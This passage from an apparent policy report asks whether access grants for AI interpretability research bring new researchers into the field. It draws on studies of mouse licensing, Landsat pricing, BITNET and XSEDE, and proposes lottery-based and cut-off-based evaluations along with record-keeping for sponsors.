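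A tool can also influence research by making some kinds of work easier. Tinker grants encourage experiments on training, and text-only API credits encourage studies of behaviour, even if the sponsor never rejects a proposal about activations. Free tools with no conditions attached can have the same effect. DeepMind's SAEs made SAE features much easier to study in Gemma than in most other models, which is probably why some researchers chose Gemma. This is useful when it lets people build on each other's work, but it can leave many of them using the same outdated method.

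### What happens when a sponsor withdraws a service

The argument is strongest on withdrawal, because companies often change or retire their products. Thinking Machines dropped the Llama models from Tinker in June 2026. It can also change its grant terms at any time, and the new terms take effect as soon as it posts them. A change of owner could have a similar effect, as OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire showed.

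Open weights give a good deal of protection, because other laboratories can check results without the sponsor's service. They can even use the same SAEs to check findings made on Ember, Goodfire's first hosted service, according to Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*.

This works less well for models as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which few laboratories have enough GPUs to run. Open weights don't help with findings about a closed model. If OpenAI retires a version of GPT, nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on it.

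Some funders want researchers to have their own machines. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* warns that rented computing is becoming more expensive and may become unreliable, and invites proposals for local computing. Owning hardware prevents a company from cutting off access, but the researcher has to maintain it, and it may be too small for the next generation of models.

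Sponsors may withdraw, but they also pay for projects as large as Gemma Scope 2, which few universities could have funded. If companies stopped paying for such projects, outsiders would have more independence but far fewer tools. This argument for sponsorship is strongest for tools that researchers can download and keep, and much weaker for a one-year subscription, which leaves them with nothing to run once it ends.

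Public services can also close, and the long-term funding of both NDIF and NAIRR is uncertain. But public funders usually announce an end date in advance, which gives a doctoral student more time to plan than a change to a company's terms does. A grantee is safest assuming that any hosted service could close before they finish.

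## What happened when other sciences opened access to research tools

No interpretability programme appears to have compared its grantees with similar researchers who did not receive grants. Economists have made such comparisons in other sciences using natural experiments, events that suddenly made a research tool cheaper or easier to get for some people or purposes but not others.

### Genetically engineered mice

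Biologists often study disease in mice with altered genes. In the 1990s, the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them. Onco mice carry an added gene that makes them prone to cancer, and Cre-lox mice let researchers turn off a gene in one organ or tissue. DuPont wanted academic users to sign a licence that required annual reports on their experiments, limited how they shared mice with colleagues, and gave the company a claim on revenue from any commercial product. Few universities signed. A laboratory that tried to develop its own mouse could lose 18 months and still infringe the patents.

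The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) negotiated easier terms for Cre-lox mice in July 1998 and for Onco mice a year later. Researchers then needed only a one-page form and a small fee, according to the American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues?* (2016). NIH's *OncoMouse® Agreement* explains that DuPont could still profit from commercial uses.

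Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, measured what happened next by counting 432,083 citations of the papers that first described 2,171 mice. Biologists usually cite the original paper when they use a mouse, so citations are a reasonable guide to how often each mouse was used. The agreements covered 130 of the mice, and the other 2,041 served as a comparison group. Most of the comparison group were "knock-out" mice, which researchers could already get easily because the University of Utah never enforced its patent.

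The study compares how citations changed in the two groups. In simplified form, its model is

expected citations = exp(γ + β + δ + ΨD)

where γ allows for some papers being more popular than others, β for the calendar year and δ for the paper's age. D is 1 for a DuPont mouse once the agreement has had time to affect publications, and 0 otherwise. Murray and colleagues estimated Ψ at 0.264. Since e^0.264 is about 1.30, the agreements raised citations by about 30%.

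They then split the citations into those from people or institutions that had cited the same mouse before and those from people or institutions citing it for the first time. They did the same for journals and for the keywords an indexing service assigned to each paper.

| Feature of the citing paper | Change where the feature was new to that mouse | Change where it was not new |
|---|---|---|
| Senior author | +38% | +13%, could be chance |
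| Institution | +27% | +13%, weak evidence |
| Keywords | +26% | −7.5%, could be chance |
| Journal | +38% | +20% |

These figures come from the 2009 draft. Aghion gave the same main estimates in *Économie de la science* (2016), published the same year as the final paper. The quality of the research doesn't seem to have suffered, because citations from leading journals rose by 41%.

The study by Murray and colleagues is good evidence that researchers took up a tool they hadn't used before, but much weaker evidence that they were new to mouse genetics. It counted an author as new if that person had never been the senior author of a paper citing the mouse in question. A professor with twenty years' experience of other engineered mice would count as new, but a first-year doctoral student in a laboratory that already used the mouse would not. New senior authors were also common before the agreements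 had any effect. Across the whole sample, an average mouse paper got 11.7 citations a year from new senior authors and 3.9 from returning ones.

The advantage for new authors also shrinks under a stricter test that allows for a separate trend in the DuPont mice. In Aghion's slides, this test gives an immediate increase of 12% for new senior authors and 3% for returning ones, though either could be due to chance. Both effects grow by about 5% a year, which implies increases of roughly 44% and 30% after five years.

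The two kinds of mice also led to different kinds of research. Cre-lox mice had been very hard to get, and after the agreement their citations in basic research journals more than doubled. Onco mice had been available from a nonprofit supplier, the Jackson Laboratory, but anyone who used them for applied work risked a lawsuit. Their citations rose by 57% in applied journals but did not rise measurably in basic ones. Researchers seem to have responded to the particular barrier that the agreement removed. However, only 28 of the mice were Cre-lox, so a few popular ones could have strongly affected the Cre-lox result.

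In the published version of *Of Mice and Academics*, Aghion, Murray and colleagues (2016) found no decline in the development of new mice when access became easier, even though having less control over the mice might have discouraged people from developing them.

### Cheaper satellite images

Landsat, a NASA programme, has photographed the Earth from space since 1972. Between 1985 and 1995, a private operator charged $4,400 per image and didn't let buyers share them. The US government then took the programme back, cut the price to $2,500 and allowed scientists to share images for free. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, calculate that a typical study of change over time needed at least six images. Six images would have cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it, or nothing if a colleague already had them. Landsat images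 became free for everyone only in 2008, according to *Benefits of the free and open Landsat data policy*.

Nagaraj and colleagues collected about 24,000 papers that used or mentioned Landsat and identified the places each one studied. They divided the Earth's surface into blocks about 115 miles across. By 1985, clouds and technical faults had left some blocks with far fewer good images than others. The new policy should have mattered more where more good images were for sale, so the researchers compared blocks with above-average and below-average coverage.

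The number of papers per block roughly tripled in the well-photographed blocks relative to the others, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold. Both increases started from a very low base, since the average block had 0.15 papers a year. Landsat papers also grew faster after 1995 than a separate sample of more than 50,000 papers in earth and environmental science, so growing interest in the environment is unlikely to explain the result.

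Researchers with fewer resources gained most. The number of papers from universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world increased by more than the number from the top 50. Output also grew faster in low- and middle-income countries than in rich ones. Many researchers in South America, Africa, Eastern Europe, the Middle East and China first published research using Landsat satellite data after 1995.

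A university ranked 150th in the world is still a strong research university, though, so the ranking comparison provides little evidence about small teaching colleges. For the comparison between countries, Nagaraj and colleagues assigned each paper to the poorest of its authors' countries. A paper by five Americans and one Kenyan would therefore count as Kenyan, even if the Americans had bought the images and led the work.

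The newcomers also studied different places and subjects. Nagaraj and colleagues defined newcomer papers as those whose authors had not used Landsat during the commercial period. These papers introduced 3,982 places that no earlier Landsat paper had studied, compared with 1,965 for papers with at least one experienced author. Newcomers wrote more papers, and each was also 15% more likely to introduce a new place. Outside the United States, the new places were an average of 3,196 km from the authors who studied them, and would have been an average of 5,799 km from experienced Landsat researchers. One newcomer paper used Landsat to study the spread of a disease carried by freshwater snails in China's Sichuan province, a subject that Western researchers might never have chosen.

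The results about newcomers are descriptive, unlike the comparison between blocks. Some newcomers were probably doctoral students who would have started using Landsat by 2005 whatever it cost. Science was also growing quickly in China and several other countries during the 1990s. The overall increase in papers remained when Nagaraj and colleagues left out Chinese locations, but that doesn't show how many of the new Chinese authors started because images became cheaper.

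### An early academic network

BITNET was a computer network that let academics exchange email and files. It began with two universities in 1981 and became the largest academic network in the world by the end of the decade. *Restructuring Research* (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2006) used the dates universities joined to study how cheaper communication changed research.

"Restructuring Research" (Agrawal and Goldfarb, 2008) studied whether US universities collaborated more after joining Bitnet, an early computer network. It examined papers in seven electrical engineering journals from 1981 to 1991 and found 270 US universities, which make 36,315 possible pairs. For each pair, it compared the chance of publishing together before and after both had joined, relative to pairs in which at least one hadn't. Collaboration rose by about 40% when both had joined. It didn't rise when only one had, which makes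 sense because researchers couldn't use the network to write to someone who wasn't on it.

Agrawal and Goldfarb split the universities into three equal tiers by how much NSF research funding they had received before the study period. The table converts their estimates into the number of extra pairs that published together each year.

| Pair of universities | Change per 10,000 pairs a year | Strength of evidence |
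|---|---|---|
| Top and top | −16 | Could be chance |
| Top and middle | +18 | Strong |
| Top and bottom | +1 | Could be chance |
| Middle and middle | +5 | Weak |
| Middle and bottom | 0 | Could be chance |
| Bottom and bottom | −4 | Weak |

Collaborations between top-tier and middle-tier universities increased by 133%, a large percentage because they had been rare. Weak evidence suggests that middle-tier universities also published more papers in total after joining. Bottom-tier universities had no measurable gains. Agrawal and Goldfarb (2008) reached the same main conclusions in the published version.

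The largest gain was for top and middle universities within 100 km of each other, even though email saves the most trouble for people who are far apart. These nearby universities gained about 142 extra pairs per 10,000, compared with 12 to 23 at greater distances. The study's examples include MIT and Northeastern, which now leads NDIF. Agrawal and Goldfarb suggest that email works best alongside in-person meetings. They also looked at the careers of researchers in 163 of the collaborations and found that many had previously been at the same university, usually as professor and student. BITNET seems to have done more to help people work with those they already knew than to introduce strangers.

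Universities chose when to join BITNET, so an ambitious university might have joined and sought more collaborators at the same time. Agrawal and Goldfarb acknowledge that they couldn't fully rule this out. Their case is stronger because collaboration didn't rise in the years before joining and increased most clearly two or three years afterwards. The seven journals published a fairly steady number of papers, so the study can measure changes in who wrote them but not whether BITNET increased research overall.

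A later study, *ICT, Collaboration, and Innovation*, found that inventors with links to universities obtained substantially more patents after BITNET arrived, mainly in new teams. Corporate inventors without such links did not, so a general rise in patenting is less likely to explain the result.

### Free supercomputer time

XSEDE, an NSF programme that started in 2011, gave researchers time on supercomputers across the United States. It is the closest of these examples to NAIRR, because researchers had to apply and reviewers assessed their requests.

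Wang, von Laszewski and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Scientific Impact of XSEDE*, matched 15,042 papers from XSEDE and its predecessor to a database of about 57 million. The supported papers had 4.3 times as many citations as the average paper. Part of this gap comes from the mix of subjects, since the ratio was only 2.9 within physics and 2.3 within chemistry, the two largest fields. (The highest ratio, 30.5, was for art, based on 62 papers.) XSEDE papers also tended to rank in the upper half of their journal issues.

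None of this shows what the computing time achieved, because the reviewers may have chosen teams that were already good. Suppose they gave time to 50 teams whose papers would have averaged 30 citations without it, and rejected 50 teams whose papers would have averaged 10. The chosen teams' papers would average three times as many citations even if the supercomputers made no difference. Wang and colleagues compared XSEDE papers with other published papers, not with papers by rejected applicants, so they couldn't separate the effect of the computing time from the effect of selection.

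*Comparing the Consumption of CPU Hours with Scientific Output* (Knepper and Börner, 2016) describes an earlier analysis that found no strong link between a project's computing use and its number of papers or citations. A link appeared only when the projects in each scientific field were added together, which could just mean that large fields use more computing and also publish more. The weak link for individual projects doesn't prove that the computing time was useless, because some questions need far more computing per paper than others.

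XSEDE relied on researchers to report their own publications. Of the 2,882 entries that Knepper and Börner received, 222 were papers that researchers had written before their projects and used to support their applications for computing time. Counting these papers would overstate how much research XSEDE supported.

The number of institutions with researchers using XSEDE rose from 462 in its first year to 571 in its fifth, but these figures don't show how many had no other access to a supercomputer. The heaviest users included the University of Illinois, Carnegie Mellon and the University of California San Diego, all of which hosted XSEDE centres. Researchers there may have found it easier to get help, or these universities may have attracted people who already used supercomputers.

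Comparisons between whole universities have the same problem. HPCwire's *Making the Case for HPC Just Got Easier* (2015) describes a Clemson University study of 212 institutions, some of which had a supercomputer among the world's 500 fastest. The study accounted for the number of academic staff and the test scores of new graduate students, and found some of the largest benefits in chemistry. But a university that can afford such a machine can probably also afford well-known professors and good laboratories. Scientific Computing World's *Collaboration aims to shed light on the impact of research supercomputing* announced a project to link XSEDE's records to universities' research spending. The linked records could at least show what other money the users had.

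### Which access grants resemble mice and images

The mouse and Landsat results apply best to resources that researchers can download, keep and share, such as TransformerLens, Gemma Scope 2 and the weights of open models, because scientists can likewise breed mice and copy satellite images. Supercomputer hours and Tinker credits are gone once someone uses them, which makes them more like XSEDE, where the evidence is much weaker.

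The mouse agreements and the Landsat price cut also applied to every academic researcher who wanted the tool, and no panel chose which projects could use the mice. NDIF's open registration is similar, but a competitive programme such as Schmidt Sciences' may have a very different effect.

Both changes were also permanent, so a laboratory could buy cages, train a student and plan several years of experiments around a Cre-lox mouse. A researcher with a three-month NAIRR award has much less reason to make such investments.

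### What should carry over

People will probably use interpretability tools more when access gets easier, and many will be new to the tool they use, but fewer will be new to the field. Someone who has published on GPT-2 small and then uses NDIF to study Llama 3.1 405B would count as new by the mouse study's standard, despite already working in interpretability. A programme that reports only its number of first-time users could therefore greatly exaggerate how much it has widened the field.

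Newcomers from other disciplines or countries will probably ask different questions. Landsat's new users studied places near home, and the mouse agreements led to research with new keywords. In interpretability, a biologist might study a protein model, or a linguist might study how a model represents a language few AI researchers speak. This is a good reason for sponsors to look beyond computer science departments.

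The terms of access probably matter as well as the price. DuPont's licence required researchers to report on their work and give up some control over its results, and Landsat's operator prohibited sharing. Both restrictions ended when the price fell, so neither study can separate the two effects. Still, they suggest that a clause like Thinking Machines' right to approve publications could deter some researchers even when the credits are free. NIH negotiated simple terms with DuPont once for the whole academic community, so individual scientists didn't have to bargain. NSF could usefully try the same with companies that offer credits to researchers.

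Strong universities outside the very top are likely to gain more from access than those with little research. BITNET followed this pattern, and Landsat's ranking comparison is consistent with it. BITNET is the loosest of the comparisons because it connected people instead of giving them a scientific instrument, but it is relevant because newcomers to interpretability seem to lack experienced colleagues. If they need such colleagues as much as GPUs, access will help most where they can find them. A sponsor could help less connected researchers by pairing them with established groups, ideally ones near enough to visit.

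### Where interpretability differs

Many laboratories already knew how to breed and study engineered mice before DuPont relaxed its terms. The sample in the mouse study included papers on almost 1,900 knock-out mice. Interpretability is a much younger field, and a researcher who gets access to a large model may not know which experiment to run on it.

This difference may be smaller than it looks. The growth of the interpretability workshop suggests that many people are eager to do this research, and coding agents can help them with the programming, although easier access to large models won't fix a badly designed experiment.

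Interpretability tools also change much faster. In the mouse study, the increase in citations was 22% in the first three years after a two-year adjustment period, and 43% after that. Tinker dropped its Llama models eight months after launching, and DeepMind had already made SAEs a lower priority when it released Gemma Scope 2. AI projects tend to be short, so newcomers may arrive sooner than they did in biology, but a tool that lasts a year or two could still be out of date before most potential users have learnt it. Code libraries that support new models and methods should have more time to attract users.

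Interpretability tools are also less dependable. A biologist who orders a knock-out mouse can be fairly confident about which gene is missing, but a researcher can be much less sure that the label on an SAE feature is right. More users could therefore produce many more papers without a similar increase in reliable findings. The mouse and Landsat studies both found more highly regarded papers as well as more papers overall, but it would be risky to assume the same for interpretability, especially now that AI can write a plausible paper about a poor experiment.

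Free access did not harm the supply of new research mice, but it might harm the supply of new interpretability tools. Academics who develop a mouse can build a career on the papers that describe it, even if they give the animals away. Many of the largest interpretability tools, however, come from companies, whose reasons for releasing them can change.

Finally, many interpretability researchers can already run small models on a laptop and larger ones through NDIF, so another grant for the same kind of work may add little. The mouse study provides weak evidence for this. Citations rose by 47% for Cre-lox mice, which had been very hard to get, and by 27% for Onco mice, which the Jackson Laboratory was already supplying. The difference could be due to chance, given the small number of Cre-lox mice.

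Today's closest equivalent to the Cre-lox mice of the 1990s is probably the internals of closed models such as Claude or GPT-6, which most outsiders can't study at any price. If the mouse results are a guide, letting researchers experiment on these models through structured access would attract more new research than giving them more credits for models that anyone can already download. Unlike laboratories that could breed their own Cre-lox mice from a single pair, these researchers would depend on the developer to keep the service running.

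## How to measure whether a programme widens the field

To tell whether access grants widen the field of interpretability, a sponsor needs to know how many grantees were new to the subject, how many stayed, and how many would have started without a grant. The sponsor can get the first two numbers from good records. Estimating the third requires a comparison group, and rejected applicants are usually the best source.

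### Why users, credits and papers are not enough

Research services usually report how much people use them. For example, ACCESS, the NSF programme that replaced XSEDE, counted 58,952 users, 2,082 institutions, 4,542 publications and 9.7 billion CPU hours between September 2022 and June 2026. These figures don't show how many users were beginners and how many had worked on supercomputers for decades.

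Each count also has its own problem. User counts may include people who ran one test and never came back. Spending on credits can rise while the number of groups falls, because one laboratory that trains many models can use as many credits as fifty beginners who probe small ones. Heavy spending also doesn't guarantee good research, as *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) argues for language-processing papers. Paper counts favour experienced groups, which publish faster, and include work that would have appeared without the grant.

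### Measures that could show widening

The most direct measure is the share of newcomers among authors of papers on model internals. The sponsor should decide which papers count and where to look for them before it sees any results. It should also check each person's record as it stood on the day they applied.

Checking only one source of publications would greatly overstate the number of newcomers. *Behind the Paper Explosion* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) studied computer science papers on the preprint site arXiv. About two-thirds of the authors active there in 2025 had first posted such a paper after 2021. But roughly three-quarters of those who joined between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere. Databases are also slow to add recent work. The study could match 98% of the authors who joined in 2010–2024 to an outside publication record, but only 89% of those who joined in 2025.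 Sponsors can avoid much of this matching by asking applicants for their ORCID, a permanent identification number for researchers.

The newcomer share needs a baseline too, because a fast-growing field has many newcomers. If 60% of a programme's grantees are new to the field, compared with 70% of its authors that year, the programme is favouring insiders. A high share may also reflect high turnover. *Analysis of Computer Science Communities Based on DBLP* (2010) found that, on average, 60% of authors at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, were new to it, while 52% were leaving.

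The Herfindahl index measures how concentrated papers are among institutions. It is the sum of the institutions' squared shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 1 if one institution publishes everything and 1/n if n institutions publish equally. Suppose four universities publish 40, 30, 20 and 10 papers a year. The index is the sum of their squared shares, 0.16 + 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.30, which is equivalent to about 3.3 equal institutions. If ten new universities then publish one paper each, the index falls to 0.25, equivalent to four equal institutions. The number of universities has more than tripled, but the new ones produce only 9% of the papers. A sponsor should therefore report both the index and the number of institutions.

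The index can also fall without newcomers, for example if the second-largest group hires people from the largest. McAleese's staff estimates for ten organisations give a rough starting point for interpretability. They imply an index of at least 0.19, which is about as concentrated as five organisations of equal size.

Geographic reach is easy to overstate. NSF reports that NAIRR has supported teams in all 50 states, but a state counts even if it has only one project. A more useful measure would be where newcomers work when they publish as first or senior author. This would also avoid the ambiguity in the Landsat study's country figures.

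Finally, a sponsor needs to know whether newcomers are still publishing two years later. One workable definition is that they publish a new paper on model internals in the third year after their first. The closest published comparison covers all of computer science. Li and colleagues followed people who first published in the subject between 2010 and 2022:

| First paper's authors | Published again within three years | Published in the third year |
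|---|---|---|
| At least one established computer scientist | 70.7% | 41.4% |
| Newcomers only | 51.5% | 27.7% |

This supports pairing newcomers with established groups, though the most promising students may also be the ones who find experienced collaborators most easily.

Retention looks much worse when measured at a single conference. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026) found that only 16% of authors at a Brazilian AI conference returned from one year to the next, compared with 46.5% of institutions. *Fifteen Years of Learning Analytics Research* (2026) counted 574 new authors at another conference between 2023 and 2025, of whom 105 had already published there again, though the most recent had barely had time to do so. Interpretability sponsors should therefore look for later papers anywhere, and track universities as well as people, because a university may continue the work after a student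 leaves. They should also ask former grantees about their jobs, since someone who joins a company may still study model internals without publishing.

### The cost of an additional entrant

In an invented example, a sponsor gives 100 grants of $5,000 each. Forty go to newcomers, who all publish on model internals. But 25 of them would have entered the field anyway, perhaps because their supervisors would have found other GPUs. The grants' additionality, measured in people, is the remaining 15.

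| Who the sponsor counts | Number | Cost per person |
|---|---|---|
| All grantees | 100 | $5,000 |
| Newcomers | 40 | $12,500 |
| Additional entrants | 15 | about $33,000 |
| Additional entrants still publishing in the third year | about 6 | about $80,000 |

The last row assumes that 41.4% stay, the better of the two rates for computer science.

Each additional entrant costs $33,000, or about eight months of a researcher's pay at the rate assumed earlier. The sponsor could ask whether stipends would bring in more people for the same money. The cost per entrant shouldn't be the only measure of the programme's value, because the other 85 grants may still have paid for good research.

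The cost per additional entrant depends heavily on how many newcomers would have entered anyway. If that number were 35 instead of 25, the cost would be $100,000. If it were 15, the cost would be $20,000. Comparing grantees with similar people who got no grant is much more convincing than asking grantees what they would have done without it, because they have an obvious reason to stress how much it helped.

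### A lottery among qualified applicants

The best comparison comes from a lottery. Reviewers reject proposals that aren't good enough, and the sponsor then draws the winners at random from the rest. Winners and losers differ only by chance, so any later difference between them must come from the grant or random variation. In the invented example, all 40 newcomers who won a lottery might have published, along with 25 of the 40 who lost.

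Comparing lottery winners with losers works only if the sponsor follows both groups equally closely and counts everyone in the group the lottery put them in, including winners who never use their credits. Enough newcomers also have to reach the lottery. If reviewers judge quality by track record, they will reject most newcomers before it starts.

The comparison is weaker if losers get similar access elsewhere or share the winners' credits. In interpretability, losers are quite likely to have access elsewhere, because NDIF is free. The lottery would then measure what the grant adds to the help already available, which is still useful to the sponsor. Stafford, Rombach and colleagues (2023), in *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding?*, recommend deciding in advance how to treat events such as a change of career or a grant from another funder.

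Lotteries can also be unfair to the strongest applicants. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a clearly better proposal may lose to a weaker one if both pass the threshold. Some funders therefore accept the best proposals, reject the worst and draw lots for the rest, as *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (2026) describes. A sponsor that does this can measure the grant's effect only on the middle group. It should also tell applicants about the draw beforehand. The Swiss National Science Foundation does so, and *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (2021) reports that applicants had neither praised nor complained about it.

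The Health Research Council of New Zealand has funded some shortlisted applicants by lottery since 2013. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity* (Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, 2024) used these lotteries to test whether the money made researchers more productive. According to HERC, a health economics centre at Oxford, the study followed 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years. Winners published 5% fewer papers than losers, but the true effect could have been anything from 33% fewer to 39% more. The study showed that the method was practical, but it had too few participants to give a useful answer.

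### The British Academy's experience

The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants by lottery since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and a random draw selects the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. The number of applicants rose from around 600 to over 1,100 a round, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025).

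In *Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change* (2025), Thomas, Barnett and Emond compared the scheme with two of the Academy's fellowships to check whether the lottery explained this rise. They estimated that the lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year. (Emond works for the Academy.) Applications increased both from the Russell Group, a set of research-intensive universities, and from other universities. The share of awards to researchers outside Oxford, Cambridge and London, or with no institution, rose only from 85% to 87%. A lottery may therefore encourage people to apply without doing much to shift the balance between institutions.

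Ethnic diversity changed more. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage made up 13% of applicants before the lottery and 19% afterwards, while their share of awards rose from 11% to 17%. Both shares rose by six percentage points, which suggests that the change in awards came mainly from the change in who applied.

None of these figures shows whether award holders were new to their subjects or what the money helped them achieve. The Academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because grants last up to two years and the first three years were too short to follow the results. It is working with Adrian Barnett and Philip Clarke, who also worked on the New Zealand study.

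### Applicants just above and below the cut-off

Sponsors that don't want a lottery can compare applicants who only just won a grant with those who only just missed one. Suppose reviewers score proposals out of 100 and the money runs out at 72. Applicants who scored 73 and 71 are probably very similar. If the chance of publishing jumps at 72, the grant is the most likely reason. Economists call this a regression discontinuity.

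Reviewers' inconsistency helps with this measurement because it makes the ranking of applicants near the funding line partly a matter of luck. *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), a review of the evidence, describes an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which found that 59% would sometimes have missed out if different reviewers had scored them.

The method works only if reviewers can't adjust scores to push particular people over the line, and if nothing else changes at the same score. The sponsor also has to stick to the ranking, because if staff accept a few favourites from below the line, the two groups are no longer alike. Even then, the results apply only to borderline applicants. If reviewers mark newcomers down for inexperience, few will score close to the line, and the study will provide little evidence about them.

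Sponsors also need to follow everyone they refuse, including people who never apply again. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (2019) compared young scientists who narrowly won or missed NIH grants. Narrowly missing a grant raised their later papers' average citations by 34%, even though they had about $270,000 less NIH funding over the first five years. Perhaps failure made them work harder. But a larger study across six funders, described in the Research on Research Institute's *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*, found little robust evidence for this. Refused applicants who applied again did have higher citations, but the researchers thought this was probably because people tend to reapply when their research is going well.

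A small programme may have too few applicants near the funding cutoff. *The Effect of Public Funding on Research Output* (Gush, Jaffe and colleagues, 2015), a study of 1,263 proposals to a New Zealand fund, dealt with this by using the panel's evaluations to adjust for differences between funded and unfunded applicants. This method uses far more of the data, but it assumes the evaluations capture whatever makes some applicants more likely to succeed.

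### Opening a programme in stages

If a sponsor eventually wants to reach everyone, it can open its programme to a few universities at a time and compare them with those still waiting. This could suit NDIF's workshops or Tinker's teaching grants, which reach people in groups.

The sponsor should randomise the order in which universities join, which avoids the problem with BITNET, whose universities chose when to join. The universities that join first should then differ from the others only by chance, and the sponsor can check that both groups published at similar rates beforehand.

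People at a waiting university may still get access through a collaborator, or move to a university that already has it. The wait also has to be long enough for beginners to finish a project and get it through peer review, so a wait of less than a year would miss many first publications. Measuring who is still active two years later would require some universities to wait even longer, which few sponsors are likely to accept. Sponsors could instead use staged opening to measure entry, then follow the entrants without a comparison group.

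Free downloads can't easily use any of these designs, because everyone gets access at once and nobody has to apply.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose a sponsor runs a lottery and wants to know whether grants raise the share of newcomers who publish on model internals. The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = [1.96√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

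where p₁ is the share who would publish without a grant, p₂ is the share who would publish with one, and p̄ is the average of the two. The 1.96 limits the chance of finding an effect that doesn't exist to 5%. The 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size.

For a rise from 20% to 40%, the top of the formula comes to about 3.25. Dividing by 0.2², or 0.04, gives just over 81, so each group needs 82 people. Smaller effects need much larger groups:

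| Publish without a grant | Publish with a grant | Newcomers needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 82 |
| 20% | 30% | about 290 |
| 20% | 25% | about 1,090 |

Even in the easiest case, where 40% of qualified applicants are newcomers, the sponsor needs 410 qualified applicants to find 164 newcomers for the two groups. That is far more than the 29 applicants to NDIF's European pilot.

If a fifth of winners never use the grant and a fifth of losers get equivalent access elsewhere, the difference in publication rates shrinks from 20 percentage points to 12, with 36% of winners and 24% of losers publishing. The study then needs about 228 people per group, nearly three times as many as it would otherwise need.

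A staged opening also needs more researchers, because those at the same university share supervisors and machines, which makes their results more alike. The usual correction multiplies the sample by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of researchers at each university and ρ measures how alike their results are. With 20 researchers at each university and a ρ of 0.05, the sample nearly doubles, from 82 to 160 per group. That would take eight universities with early access and eight on the waiting list.

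Sponsors with little money can run a study with fewer grants if they follow more unsuccessful applicants. If they follow four for every grantee, the study could detect a rise from 20% to 40% with 48 grantees and 192 unsuccessful applicants. Following the unsuccessful applicants takes staff time but no credits.

Small grants are much cheaper to test than large ones. Eighty-two awards would cost $410,000 at $5,000 each, but almost $25 million at Schmidt Sciences' $300,000 minimum. Most interpretability programmes would therefore have to pool their data. Large funders can also struggle to collect enough data alone. Stafford and colleagues considered a different trial, to test whether a lottery or a committee chose better health research. They estimated that it would need 1,320 applications, which one large funder with four panels would take more than seven years to collect.

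Funders can pool data across programmes. RoRI's study of early funding combined more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes through a platform that lets funders share confidential records. Interpretability sponsors would first need to agree on who counts as a newcomer. They would also need to compare successful and unsuccessful applicants within each programme before combining the results, because a year of supercomputer time is very different from $5,000 in Tinker credits.

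A sponsor can also check, without pooling, whether its panel chooses fewer newcomers than a lottery would. Stafford and colleagues suggest simulating a lottery on applications that a panel has already judged. Suppose 40 of 100 qualified applicants are newcomers and the sponsor has 50 grants. A lottery would choose 20 newcomers on average, and between 15 and 25 about 95% of the time. If the panel chose only 10, it was clearly favouring experienced applicants. The simulation costs the sponsor almost nothing, but it can't show what the grants achieved.

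### What to record from the first day

Most of these studies become impossible if the sponsor deletes the records of people it refuses. It should keep the following for every applicant:

- **Identity:** name, ORCID, institution, country, career stage and date of application.
- **Experience:** earlier work on model internals, which someone checks before the funding decision, using the same rules for everyone.
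- **Existing access:** GPUs, hosted services, supervisors and other grants, along with what the applicant plans to do if refused.
- **The decision:** each reviewer's scores, the final ranking, the cut-off, and the reason for any exception. For a lottery, the sponsor also needs a list of everyone in the draw and their chances of winning.
- **Use of the grant:** what the person received, when they used it and for which experiments.
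- **Access from elsewhere:** any similar help that winners or losers got later.
- **Results:** papers, released code, failed projects, co-authors and jobs after one, two and three years.
- **Consent:** permission to contact the person later and share their data with other funders for research.

Refused applicants have little reason to answer surveys, so the main outcome should be measured from public sources such as papers. Some people will still be hard to trace. Wang studied 10,625 papers that a large AI conference had rejected, and could verify later citations for only about 70% of them. Sponsors should report how many people they could not trace in each group, because losing track of more refused applicants than recipients could make a useless grant look effective.

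A sponsor planning a lottery could use RoRI's *A checklist for funder experiments with partial randomisation* (2022). The sponsor should also publish its choice of main outcome before the first draw. Otherwise, it could measure ten outcomes and report only the one that improved.

### Which results would count as widening

The clearest evidence would come from comparing winners and losers separately for newcomers and experienced researchers:

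| Measure | Widening | Mere help to insiders | No effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomers who publish on model internals | More winners than losers | Little difference | Little difference |
| Newcomers still publishing two years later | More winners than losers | Little difference | Little difference |
| Experienced researchers' output | Could go either way | Higher among winners | Little difference |
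| Concentration across institutions | Probably falls | Steady or rises | No change due to the grants |

A programme that helps both newcomers and insiders should still count as widening the field. If more newcomers publish once but the number who stay doesn't rise, the programme has widened the field only temporarily. Concentration is weaker evidence than the first two measures, because one small programme is unlikely to change the index for the whole field, and other events easily could.

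A sponsor also has to distinguish grants that have no effect from a study too small to detect one. If 20% of newcomers publish in both groups of 82, the estimated effect is zero, but the 95% margin of error is about 12 percentage points either way, so the grants could still have raised the publication rate from 20% to 30%. Reducing the margin to five points would take about 490 people per group. Before the study starts, the sponsor should decide the smallest effect that would justify the cost, and conclude that the grants don't work only if the results rule out an effect that large or larger.

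### What programmes publish now

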